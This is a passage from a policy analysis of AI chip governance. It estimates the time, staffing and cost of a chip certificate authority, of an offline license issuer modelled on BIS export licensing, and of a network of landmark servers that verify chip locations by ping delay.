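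The authority also needs a written certificate policy that states who may request a certificate, how a factory proves that a key came from a real chip, and what happens after a mistake. The US government's certificate system for national security networks is one model. CNSS's *National Security Systems (NSS) Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) X.509 Certificate Policy* sets out how the National Security Agency runs the root and other agencies either run authorities beneath it or obtain certificates from a shared provider, all under one policy.

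Outside auditors then check that staff follow the policy. For a chip authority, they would also have to visit the factories, because even a perfectly guarded root key would not stop a production manager from obtaining certificates for extra keys. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to websites, guards against a similar abuse by putting every request through the same automated checks and giving its staff no manual way to issue a certificate.

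### How long comparable systems took

According to Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, two groups with the same idea joined forces in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit to run the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. It issued its first certificate that browsers would accept on September 14, 2015 and opened to the public on December 3, about 31 months after the founding. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) dates the start of technical work to 2014, so that work took less than two years.

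The greater difficulty was getting browsers to trust a newcomer. Let's Encrypt's founders looked into buying a root key that browsers already trusted, estimated to cost $1 million to $8 million, but never bought one. In October 2014 they signed an agreement with IdenTrust, an established authority, which vouched for their certificates with its own root. The major browser and operating system makers had all accepted Let's Encrypt's root by August 2018, 32 months after the service opened. Without IdenTrust, the public launch might have come years later.

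A chip authority would have an easier time getting its root key accepted than Let's Encrypt did. Let's Encrypt needed acceptance on billions of phones and computers, whereas only the landmark operators, the license issuer and a few auditors need a copy of the chip root key, and a regulator can instruct them to install it. Resistance would come from chip designers, who would have to give the authority access to their factories, and from foreign governments that might distrust an American root key.

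The running costs are a better guide, because they show how little volume matters.

| Let's Encrypt | 2015 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 8–9 | 12 |
| Yearly budget | $1 million | $2.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Website domains served | 300,000 | 63 million | 500 million |

By early 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing over six million certificates a day from three racks of equipment at two sites, several times the number that the example fleet would need in total. At their 2019 rate of about 450 signatures a second, its modules could sign certificates for the whole fleet in 37 minutes. *What It Costs to Run Let's Encrypt* (Aas, 2016) gives a budget of $2.91 million for 2017. Most of that, $2.06 million, was for ten employees, with $200,000 for hardware and software, $300,000 for hosting and audits, and $350,000 for legal and administrative work. The budget understates the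 full cost because sponsors donated services and lent engineers, especially before the launch.

Signing the DNS root took much less time once the government had decided what it wanted. NTIA's *Final Report on DNSSEC Deployment in the Root Zone* (2010) refers to technical requirements that the Commerce Department issued on October 26, 2009. ICANN and VeriSign designed the system, and the signed root went into service on July 15, 2010, eight and a half months after the requirements were issued and in the month they had originally planned.

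A good part of those months went into a cautious trial. ICANN's *Root Zone DNSSEC Deployment Technical Status Update* (2010) records that between January 27 and May 5, 2010, the operators of the 13 root servers switched, one group at a time, to a version whose signatures were deliberately impossible to validate. This let them see whether the larger messages broke anything before anyone relied on the signatures. The two key ceremonies fell within the last month. A chip authority could likewise run test certificates for three months, with no penalty for a chip that fails.

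Reaching agreement took longer than the ceremonies. Engineers had published the standard for DNS signatures in 2005, and IANA's *Initial Root DNSSEC Design and Launch (2008-2010)* describes a long consultation and design process before the signing. A chip authority would likely need more time than ICANN and VeriSign, which were experienced operators with no factories to supervise and only a handful of keys to certify. Eight and a half months is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast for a chip authority.

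Government testing can add a longer delay. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, and federal agencies can generally buy only modules that have passed it. A private laboratory tests the module, usually over several months, and sends a report to reviewers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner. In 2023 and 2024 vendors commonly waited more than a year for the review, and the whole process could take about two years, most of it spent in a queue. NIST has tried to shorten the queue by issuing interim certificates, so waits may have changed.

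The authority can avoid this queue by buying modules that already have a certificate. But a rule requiring validation of the security module inside each AI chip would put chip designers in the queue. New generations of AI chips arrive every two years or less, so a designer that submitted a finished chip could receive the certificate about when the chip's successor went on sale. A regulator that needs to act quickly should require validated modules for the authority's own keys and accept an independent security review of the chips instead of validation.

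### Two estimates

The cheaper option is to extend what a designer already has. NVIDIA would send results to the regulator, cover Hopper chips as it does newer ones, supply copies of the expected hashes, give notice of changes, and admit auditors to the factories and key ceremonies. Most of this is software and contracts. Six to twelve months seems realistic, since NVIDIA began requiring Fleet Intelligence abroad less than seven months after releasing it. Eight extra staff would cost $1.9 million a year, at the $240,000 per person that the Congressional Budget Office assumes for BIS, and hosting and audits might add $500,000.

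A designer whose chips have identity keys but no attestation service would probably need one to two years to set one up, judging by NVIDIA's 15 months. A designer whose chips have no protected key would need new hardware. Petrie expects a more secure hardware version of offline licensing to take two to four years to reach new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a separate security device mounted alongside the chip would take one to two years to develop and another to produce and retrofit.

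An independent authority could also use the keys that designers already put in their chips. It would collect each chip's public key from the factory, sign its own certificate for that key, and give the certificate to the landmark servers, so nothing on the chip would have to change. Setting up the authority from scratch would probably take 18 to 30 months. The upper figure is close to the time Let's Encrypt took, and the lower one assumes that the government settles the policy early and orders designers to cooperate. Hiring an existing operator could cut the time to about a year. DigiCert, a commercial certificate company, already runs authorities for industry consortia alongside a separate registration authority.

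Fifteen staff at the same average would cost $3.6 million a year, and secure sites, audits, legal work and replacement equipment could add $1 million to $2 million. The set-up figure in the table assumes two years at half that staffing, plus $2 million to $5 million for secure rooms, modules, software and the first audits.

| | Extending NVIDIA's system | Building an independent authority |
|---|---|---|
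| Lead time | 6–12 months | 18–30 months, or about 12 with an existing operator |
| Set-up cost | $2–4 million | $6–9 million |
| Running cost per year | $2–3 million | $4.5–6 million |
| Running cost per chip per year, example fleet | $2–3 | $4.50–6 |
| Remaining dependence on the designer | Keys, hashes, certificate status and the checks themselves | Honest keys from the factory, and expected hashes |

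These figures are rough, and the costs are less certain than the times because neither NVIDIA nor the DNS root's operators have published a comparable budget. Both columns leave out the license key, which would need its own modules and ceremony, and any new secure rooms at factories. Each designer would have to pay for its own extension, while one independent authority could serve them all, so the cost difference would narrow as more companies came under the rules.

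The difference in time would matter more at first. If an independent authority had to wait for the fiscal 2028 budget in October 2027, it would open between April 2029 and April 2030. The first requirement under the Chip Security Act could take effect at the end of 2027, so any location checks that began then would have to rely on the designers' own certificates.

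## The body that issues and renews chip licenses

A chip under offline licensing needs new licenses for as long as it is in use, so someone has to keep issuing them for years. A computer can sign a license file in a fraction of a second, but people have to decide which owners should get one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents a more secure hardware successor to the 2024 firmware design but leaves those decisions outside its scope.

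### What the chip does with a license

A license in Petrie's 2024 design allows a set number of clock cycles and has no expiry date, so a chip in storage uses none of its allowance. A license would have to allow about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles to last 90 days on a chip running nonstop at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

1. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuses any version older than the minimum in its permanent memory.
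2. It looks in its memory for a license and checks the signature, the chip number, the license number and whether the allowance is a sensible figure (a negative one fails, for example).
3. It permanently records the license number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works.
4. At zero, it halts and looks for another license. If the owner has already loaded one, the chip returns to step 2 and carries on almost at once.
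5. If it finds none, it displays an error message asking for more licenses and refuses to compute. A valid license will restart it, however long it has been idle.

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. The first is firmware verification with rollback protection, which stops an owner from loading software without the licensing code. The second is permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change, to hold the chip's number and a record of used licenses. Attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging would help but matter less. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 implies that it has both features, but does not give the amount of free secure memory.

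That memory may limit how many licenses a chip can use. The safest record is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 100 fuses would last about two years with Petrie's 7.7-day sample license and almost 25 years with 90-day licenses. Restarts use up fuses too, because a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. A chip that restarted every month would use up 100 fuses in about eight years, even with 90-day licenses.

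The 2025 design avoids the fuses but needs far more signatures. It spreads thousands of small circuits through the chip, each of which blocks an essential operation until it receives its own license. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit generates a random number, and the issuer signs a license that works only for that number. Petrie's example has 1,000 circuits per chip and two licenses per circuit per day. A million chips would therefore need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is roughly 50 times the rate Let's Encrypt's signing modules achieved in 2019. The issuer would need a much larger signing system but would not have to make more decisions about owners.

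### How many officers the issuer needs

If the issuer gives every chip in the example fleet a 90-day license, it has to sign about 11,000 licenses a day (1,000,000 chips ÷ 90 days). If it decides site by site, it makes about 11 decisions a day (1,000 sites ÷ 90 days), or roughly 4,060 a year. If an officer needs five days per decision to check who owns the site, read its location records, question the owner and write up the result, the decisions take 20,300 officer-days a year. With each officer working 220 days a year, the issuer needs about 92 officers.

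The staff would cost $22 million a year, or $22 per chip, at the $240,000 per employee that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes for BIS. CBO's estimate for the whole Chip Security Act allows for ten employees.

The result depends heavily on the length of the license and on how much of the renewal work software can do. License length determines how soon a chip stops working after the issuer refuses to renew, and it doesn't have to match the time between full reviews. The issuer could review each site once a year and let software approve the other renewals unless something had changed, such as the owner or the result of a location check. The last column of the table assumes that software refers 5% of those renewals to an officer, who spends five days on each.

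| License length | Signatures per day | Site renewals per year | Officers, if they decide every renewal | Officers, with yearly reviews and 5% referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 days (Petrie's sample) | 130,000 | 47,300 | 1,075 | 75 |
| 30 days | 33,000 | 12,200 | 277 | 35 |
| 90 days | 11,000 | 4,060 | 92 | 26 |
| 180 days | 5,600 | 2,030 | 46 | 24 |
| 365 days | 2,700 | 1,000 | 23 | 23 |

Weekly licenses are practical only with automation, and even then false alarms take up a lot of staff time. At 7.7 days, the 75 officers would spend about 70% of their time on referrals.

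Five officer-days per decision is a cautious estimate compared with BIS's current pace. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS processed 37,943 export license applications in 2023, and that its licensing division had 218 positions in fiscal 2024. That is about 174 applications per position, or 1.3 working days each, and at that pace 23 officers could decide every 90-day renewal. But many export applications are routine, and the 1.3-day figure leaves out the time that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State spend on them. On the other hand, some of the 218 positions are for people who write rules instead of reviewing applications.

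Real fleets would probably require fewer but harder decisions. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes BIS records from December 2025 to May 2026 that show the bureau approving 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers in 21 applications. The records list these chips as approved but not shipped. At an average of about 42,000 chips per application, the example fleet would need 24 decisions every 90 days, or 97 a year. Five officer-days would be far too few for most of these decisions. One Nvidia application was for 445,000 chips for Tencent.

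The first round takes longest because every site needs a decision before its chips start running the licensing firmware. A staff of 92 officers would need about three months to complete it, and a staff of 26 would need more than ten. Hiring would add 100 days, the federal average, and training an assumed three months. The larger staff could therefore open the service nine or ten months after funding arrives, and the smaller staff after about 17 months. Petrie estimates that deploying the firmware would take a year.

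Managers, lawyers, engineers and appeal reviewers might add a third to the payroll. Running costs would then be about $29 million a year with 92 officers or $8 million with 26. Salaries paid before opening would total roughly $15 million or $9 million, and software and secure signing sites would probably add several million.

### Criteria, evidence and appeals

Officers need written criteria, and the January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China is the closest model. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that an exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will stay within 50% of equivalent shipments to U.S. users. Exporters must also document who will use the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized remote access. The supply conditions make sense only at the time of sale, but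 an issuer would have to ask about users, resale and remote access again at renewal.

Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can audit these promises once the chips are in China, where shell companies can hide the real buyer. Once an exporter has its export license and a buyer has its chips, they have little reason to answer further questions. Chip licensing would help by giving the buyer a strong reason to answer, though not necessarily truthfully, because the chips would otherwise stop working within 90 days.

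Even U.S. government departments have trouble getting the evidence they need to review export applications. GAO found that they had to search several classified and unclassified systems, and that officials sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a dispute process in which they would receive the missing information. A chip license issuer couldn't work this way with a renewal due every 90 days. It would need one case file per site with the register entry, location results and inspection reports.

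Owners also need a way to appeal. BIS's under secretary decides appeals against export license decisions. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg article carried by TTNews, reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every application. An owner gains little by appealing to the person who made the decision, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps most such disputes out of court. A body that licenses chips would therefore need different people to review appeals.

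The issuer would also need to decide whether the chips can run during an appeal. If they stay off, an owner who wins after three months has still lost three months of computing. If the issuer grants temporary licenses, a smuggler can appeal to gain time. One compromise would be to grant temporary licenses only where inspectors have recently counted the chips.

### How long BIS takes to decide

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process an export license application in fiscal 2023. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the average was 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when it processed about 30,500 applications. The bureau says that 62 days is well below the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. The semiconductor companies' trade association found that its members waited an average of 76 days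 in the first half of 2025 for licenses to export to allies. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that such exports need a license only if the chips could go into missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so these cases may be harder than usual.

Exporters report longer waits in surveys. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and frustrated companies may have been more likely to reply. These figures and BIS's shorter average could both be right, because BIS counts only applications it has finished. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some applications have been pending for one to two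 years. Thousands of quick approvals can also keep the average low even if a few hundred are very slow.

Even the official average wait would be too long for 90-day chip licenses. With a 62-day wait, an owner would have to apply by day 28 of the current license, and about 690 of the 1,000 sites would have an application pending at any moment. With a 180-day wait, an owner would have to apply 90 days before the current license began. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide every application within 90 days, but quarterly renewals would need a much shorter limit.

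Renewals should go faster than first-time export applications, since the officer already knows the site. The issuer could also send only difficult cases to other departments for review. But hiring more officers might not shorten the wait much on its own. If a case takes five days of work and 62 days to finish, it spends most of its time in a queue, with another department or with a superior.

BIS would also struggle to find the officers. Hiring 92 officers would enlarge its licensing division by 42%, but the division grew only from 217 positions in 2013 to 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53%. TTNews reports that nearly a fifth of the division's employees have since left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and that most of the bureau's extra money for 2026 is for enforcement. The existing staff will also have more export applications to review because of the November rule, BIS's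 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It extends license requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

Political attention can affect licensing speed as much as staffing does. In mid-2025, officials confirmed that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China, but JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments* reported that BIS had still issued no licenses. Months later, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. An issuer of chip licenses would face the same pressure every quarter from owners whose businesses depended on its decisions.

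### When the issuer stops

A late chip license stops a working data center, rather than delaying a sale as a late export license does. Two interruptions at BIS in 2025 would have had this effect. BIS began pausing many license reviews around February 5, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), and TTNews reports that the pause lasted months. The 43-day shutdown followed later in the year.

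If the issuer of 90-day licenses stopped work completely for 43 days and owners held no spare licenses, 11,000 more chips would halt each day, assuming expiry dates were spread evenly. By the end, 478,000 chips would be idle. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, owners would lose computing time worth about $490 million, enough to pay the 92 officers for 22 years.

A grace period would reduce the damage from an outage. The chip could keep working for a set time after its license ran out, while warning the owner. But the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal, since no new license arrives in either case, so a smuggled chip would get the same grace period as a lawful one.

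| License | Grace period | Share of fleet halted after a 43-day stoppage | Longest a diverted chip can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 days | None | 100% | 8 days |
| 30 days | None | 100% | 30 days |
| 90 days | None | 48% | 90 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 14% | 120 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 0% | 135 days |
| 365 days | None | 12% | 365 days |

Slowing a chip when its license expires would disrupt lawful owners less than stopping it, but a smuggler with enough slowed chips could still do useful work.

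In the 2024 design, a chip that restarts after a power cut has lost its allowance and needs a new license at once, so each owner should keep at least one spare license for every chip. Each spare also extends the time that a diverted chip can run. Spares would not help in the main version of the 2025 design, because each license is issued for a random number that the circuit has just generated. If a data center lost power while the issuer was down, its chips would therefore stay off until the issuer recovered. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to leave time to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Licenses of that length would last through a cut cable but not a government shutdown.

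A standby signing site protects against fire, equipment failure and the loss of the signing key. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. But a second site needs its own secure rooms, trained staff and testing before the scheme can open, and it gives thieves another place to steal the key.

It also cannot sign a license that no officer has approved. To cover missed deadlines, the issuer needs a rule that automatically renews the license of any site in good standing. Such a rule would have kept lawful data centers running through both interruptions in 2025. It would also renew the licenses of uncaught smugglers, and an understaffed issuer might come to rely on it. A site should therefore get only one or two automatic renewals in a row without an officer's review.

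A chip license issuer would need a separate channel for urgent requests and would need to answer them within hours. BIS has such a channel for export applications, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security* describes as covering urgent needs of national security and the safety of life and property.

### Whether to create the issuer in advance

The best reason to set up the issuer early is that a government could not build it during an emergency. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that governments must prepare the means to halt dangerous AI training runs worldwide before they need them. They cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. That date is uncertain, but the case for starting early doesn't depend on it.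 If hiring, training and the first reviews take 9 to 17 months, an issuer funded after a crisis began would probably not be ready in time.

Early work would also remain useful as chips improved, because Petrie's firmware and hardware versions could share a legal framework and approval process. A government could start with firmware and keep the same officers when better chips arrived. O'Gara and colleagues argue more modestly for preparing tools that governments can later choose whether to use. Licensing might even allow more trade, if it made regulators willing to approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

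The main objection is that this option is dangerous. Whoever controls the issuer can shut down lawful computing in 40 countries by not renewing licenses. The 2025 pause shows that a new administration can stop issuing licenses to everyone for reasons unrelated to any applicant. A future government could use the same power to punish a company or extract concessions from an ally. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that careless hardware controls could help governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. A license application that asks what the chips are for, as Petrie's optionally does, would give officials a detailed record of who is computing what.

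Foreign buyers can see these risks too. Nvidia stresses that its location software is not a kill switch and cannot disable a chip. Tang and Tran argue that each added layer of monitoring can push China toward its own chips and so shorten the time American controls have any effect. Offline licensing would give buyers a much stronger reason to switch to other chips than location checks do, and allies might switch as well.

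Splitting the signing power among several governments would make abuse harder but might cause more outages. Legal limits might do more to prevent abuse. Congress could list the permitted grounds for refusal, give owners access to a court, and require automatic renewal when the issuer misses a deadline. The power to stop a million chips is too great to give to an agency with BIS's recent record without at least those protections.

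A government could test the issuer before giving it the power to stop chips. Officers would make real decisions and sign licenses, while the firmware recorded each expiry and let the chip keep computing. After a year, everyone could count how many lawful chips would have stopped. Critics might still oppose the trial, because a single firmware update could make chips shut down when their licenses expire.

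## Landmark servers that check where chips are

Location checks need a network of trusted servers, but an outage in that network does much less harm than one at a license issuer, because a chip that misses a ping keeps computing. The operator can start with a small network and correct its mistakes as it learns from real replies. The servers are ordinary machines that anyone can rent. It is harder to choose where to put them and to handle chips that are where they should be but reply too slowly to confirm it.

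### From a reply time to a distance

A landmark server takes half of the measured round trip as the one-way delay, *T*. With *T* in milliseconds and light covering about 200 kilometers of fiber in each, the chip can be at most *D* kilometers away, where

*D* = 200 × *T*

The halving is safe even when the message and the reply take different routes, because neither route can be shorter than a straight line.

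In the 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne, a delay of 4.665 milliseconds means the chip in Tokyo is at most 933 kilometers from a server in Osaka, and a delay of 24.24 milliseconds means the chip in Shanghai is at most 4,848 kilometers from it. Only the 933-kilometer limit is short enough to rule out a location in China.

The paper labels both times as one-way, but ordinary ping programs report round trips. If these were round trips, the limits would shrink to 466 and 2,424 kilometers. One-way times are more believable, because Tokyo is about 400 kilometers from Osaka and a round trip of 4.665 milliseconds would need a nearly straight cable and almost no delay in the equipment along it. The conclusions hold on either reading, since Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, which is within the second chip's limit in both cases.

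The Tokyo result only narrowly excludes China, however. The nearest part of China to Osaka is the eastern tip of Jilin province, about 960 kilometers away, which is less than 30 kilometers beyond the 933-kilometer limit. Another 0.3 milliseconds on the round trip would have put part of China within the limit. Part of North Korea is already within it, although IAPS thinks a chip there could hardly reply so fast, given the country's poor connections. A server in Tokyo would rule out both countries if the round trip took 2 milliseconds, because the chip would then have to be within 200 kilometers.

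A long delay proves very little about where a chip is. The same paper gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula turns 356 milliseconds into a limit of 35,600 kilometers, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart. Such a reply to a server in Seoul would show that the chip was on and still had its key, but not where it was.

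The time that the chip takes to compute its signature also counts as distance, so designers need a reply that it can produce quickly.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise, to within about 3 meters in good conditions. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals and that data center walls often block real ones. A later IAPS design document suggests authenticated signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite system, as a supplement for sites near a restricted border. Those sites would have to install antennas.

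### What happens during a check

The later IAPS document sets out a full procedure. Chip 4471 in Malaysia would go through it roughly as follows.

1. The chip connects to one landmark server, and each side checks the other's certificate. A GPU usually cannot run the whole exchange itself, so the server's main processor relays messages that the GPU has signed.
2. The first landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the place where the chip is supposed to be.
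3. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion can slow a reply down but never speed it up, so the fastest one is closest to the true travel time.
4. Each landmark converts its time to a distance, signs the result and shares it with the others.
5. The system combines the distances into a region where the chip probably is, and compares that region with the intended location.
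6. If the result looks wrong, the system repeats the check over hours or days, and flags the chip only if the bad results continue.

Pinging chips puts little load on the servers. If three landmarks each pinged every chip in the example fleet 20 times a day, the whole network would handle about 700 pings a second. The number of servers the operator needs therefore depends on geography and hardly at all on the number of chips.

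Step 4 can use the formula above or a tighter estimate, calibrated by having the landmarks ping one another, since the distances between them are already known. If machines with a 10-millisecond delay are almost always within 900 kilometers of each other, the network can use 900 kilometers as its limit instead of the 2,000 that the formula gives. IAPS proposes a curve that about 95% of past measurements fall below. The calibrated limit will sometimes be wrong, whereas the formula is wrong only if the signal travels faster than light in fiber.

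An attacker could also break into a landmark and make it report false times. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) presents a method for combining signed measurements that stays accurate even if attackers control many of the participants. The method works only if several landmarks can reach each chip, which is one reason to have more landmarks than the distance rule requires.

### Why the count ranges from 39 to 500

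For export controls, the operator mainly needs to show that a chip is outside restricted countries. The operator can use a landmark to show this when the chip's distance limit, *D*, is smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory.

Chips in permitted locations often fail this test because internet traffic takes detours and is delayed in routers. In the Tokyo example, the limit was 933 kilometers for a chip 400 kilometers away, or 2.3 times the true distance. If that ratio were typical, a landmark 1,000 kilometers from a restricted border could clear only chips within about 430 kilometers of itself.

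| Distance from landmark to nearest restricted territory | Slowest round trip that clears a chip | Radius in which honest chips pass, at a ratio of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 ms | 43 km |
| 200 km | 2 ms | 87 km |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 430 km |
| 3,000 km | 30 ms | 1,300 km |
| 6,000 km | 60 ms | 2,600 km |

The area a landmark covers grows with the square of its distance from a restricted border, so a landmark 3,000 kilometers from the border covers 900 times as much ground as one 100 kilometers away. A handful of servers can cover South America. Taipei is less than 200 kilometers from mainland China, so a server there would clear chips in and around the city but probably not in Taichung, about 130 kilometers to the southwest. The ratio also varies by route. It was about 3.6 between Osaka and Shanghai, and if it were that high in a border region, the network would need more than twice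 as many servers there.

IAPS recommended several landmark servers each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. It concluded that several dozen at most would probably be enough. At four servers per region, the first five regions would need 20. Another 20 to 30 for cities nearer the borders of restricted countries would bring the total to 40 to 50.

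CSET's September 2026 assessment gives a range of 39 to 500 landmark servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). The lower figure matches the 2024 estimate. The upper figure is roughly what a network would need to estimate a chip's location rather than only rule out places. The later IAPS document cites research that located machines to within about 100 kilometers in Europe with 80 landmarks, and other work that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Both regions are well connected, so network quality and method can evidently matter as much as the number of servers. The document also mentions ongoing research into getting the same accuracy from fewer landmarks.

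Even a dense network can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Johor Bahru, a Malaysian data center hub, is about 25 kilometers from central Singapore, so pings could not reliably show whether a chip had crossed the border between them. They could easily show that it had not gone to China, nearly 2,000 kilometers away.

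The Chip Security Act would not require the denser network. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 15, 2025) listed ping-based verification through "a trusted, landmark server" among the acceptable mechanisms, and the June 2026 amendment kept the idea. On a plain reading, one server with a good enough distance limit would satisfy that wording.

A sensible operator would still want more than the minimum number of landmarks. If only one landmark can reach a site, its failure leaves the site unchecked, and an attacker who takes it over can make a smuggled chip pass the location check. With three landmarks in range of every site, a majority vote could override a single hijacked one. Tripling a 40-server network gives 120 servers, or fewer if neighboring servers' ranges overlap. That seems a better planning figure for the example fleet than either end of CSET's range.

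### What the network costs

The yearly cost of running the network is approximately

*C* = *N* × *h* + *P* × *s* + *X*

where *N* is the number of servers, *h* is the yearly hosting cost of each, *P* is the number of staff, *s* is the cost of each employee, and *X* covers software licenses, outside security tests and audits. IAPS's tentative figure for *h* is $2,000 to $6,500. The Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 serves for *s*, and $500,000 is an assumption for *X*.

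*P* is the least obvious number. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes five employees. Four engineers could maintain the software, servers and calibration, and two analysts could examine suspicious results. With one manager, the staff would total 12 people and cost $2.9 million a year.

| Servers | Hosting per year | Staff per year | Software and security per year | Total per year | Per chip, example fleet |
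|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | $0.1–0.3 million | $2.9 million | $0.5 million | $3.5–3.6 million | $3.50–3.60 |
| 120 | $0.2–0.8 million | $2.9 million | $0.5 million | $3.6–4.2 million | $3.60–4.20 |
| 500 | $1.0–3.3 million | $2.9 million | $0.5 million | $4.4–6.6 million | $4.40–6.60 |

At $6,500 per server a year, hosting costs more than the staff only if the network has more than 443 servers; at $2,000, it would need 1,440. Going from 39 servers to 120 adds at most about $530,000 a year, roughly the cost of two employees, so an operator should not leave gaps in coverage to save on servers. The 2024 estimate of under $1 million for several years can be about right for the machines and still be far too low for a staffed service.

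False alarms could change these figures more than the number of servers does. Chips at the same site share a network connection and will usually look suspicious together, so it makes sense to count alarms by site. If each alarm takes half a day to examine, two analysts can handle 880 a year. The example fleet has 1,000 sites, each checked daily, so the analysts can keep up only if fewer than 0.24% of the 365,000 checks a year raise an alarm. At 1%, there would be 3,650 alarms and the operator would need about eight analysts. The six extra salaries would cost $1.4 million a year, enough to host more than 200 servers even at the highest rate. Adding landmarks near the sites that cause false alarms might therefore save more than it costs.

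An operator could also save up to $1.2 million a year by dropping round-the-clock staffing. As long as a failed check only informs an investigator, most faults can wait until morning, and on-call engineers could deal with break-ins.

Setting up the network would take perhaps eight engineers for a year, at a cost of $1.9 million, and another $500,000 for outside experts to test the software by attacking it. At IAPS's figure of $1,500 to $3,000 per server, 39 servers would add about $60,000 to $120,000, and 500 would add $750,000 to $1.5 million. The total would be about $2.5 million for the 39-server network and $3.2 million to $3.9 million for the 500-server network. These figures leave out the firmware on the chips and the work of each data center, which are the responsibility of other companies.

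### Finding places for the servers

The operator can rent most landmarks from cloud companies, as IAPS recommends, instead of shipping hardware. But the cheapest server may be a poor landmark, because large cloud companies often carry traffic across their own private networks before handing it to a local internet provider, which adds delay. IAPS advises choosing data centers that connect directly to local providers, preferably providers that serve the chip owners. The operator also has to know where each rented machine is, because an error in a landmark's recorded position affects every chip check that uses it. Pings between landmarks can reveal large errors.

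In less developed regions, internet providers may send traffic between two local customers through another country. A server in the same city as a chip could then receive the chip's reply after a detour of thousands of kilometers. Renting another server from the same provider would not help, so the operator would have to find a different provider or persuade the data center to connect to one.

Two existing measurement networks give some idea of how hard global coverage is. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, started a volunteer network called RIPE Atlas in 2010. Its better-equipped machines, called anchors, are at known locations and exchange measurements continuously. Volunteers supply the machine, rack space and connection, while RIPE NCC manages the software. By the early 2020s there were several hundred anchors, but a disproportionate share were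 in Europe because their locations depended on where the volunteers were. IPinfo, a company that sells data on the locations of internet addresses, pays for servers instead of relying on volunteers. Its network, ProbeNet, had roughly a thousand servers by 2025.

IPinfo, a fairly small company, runs more servers than the top of CSET's range, which suggests that running enough landmarks is feasible. Its example is less useful for judging security, because a hijacked landmark could hide a smuggled shipment, a more serious result than the spoiled commercial data that might follow from tampering with an IPinfo server. A chip-tracking operator would want locked racks, stripped-down software and perhaps a background check on the hosting company, and some local companies will be unwilling or unable to meet these requirements.

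Renting a server takes days where a reputable provider accepts orders online. In a country with no suitable provider, the operator may have to negotiate a contract, import a machine through customs and find someone local to install it, which could easily take several months. Few of the example fleet's 40 countries should be that difficult, because a site that can power and connect 1,000 AI chips usually has decent fiber nearby. The operator could use RIPE Atlas to test network delays in each place before signing a contract.

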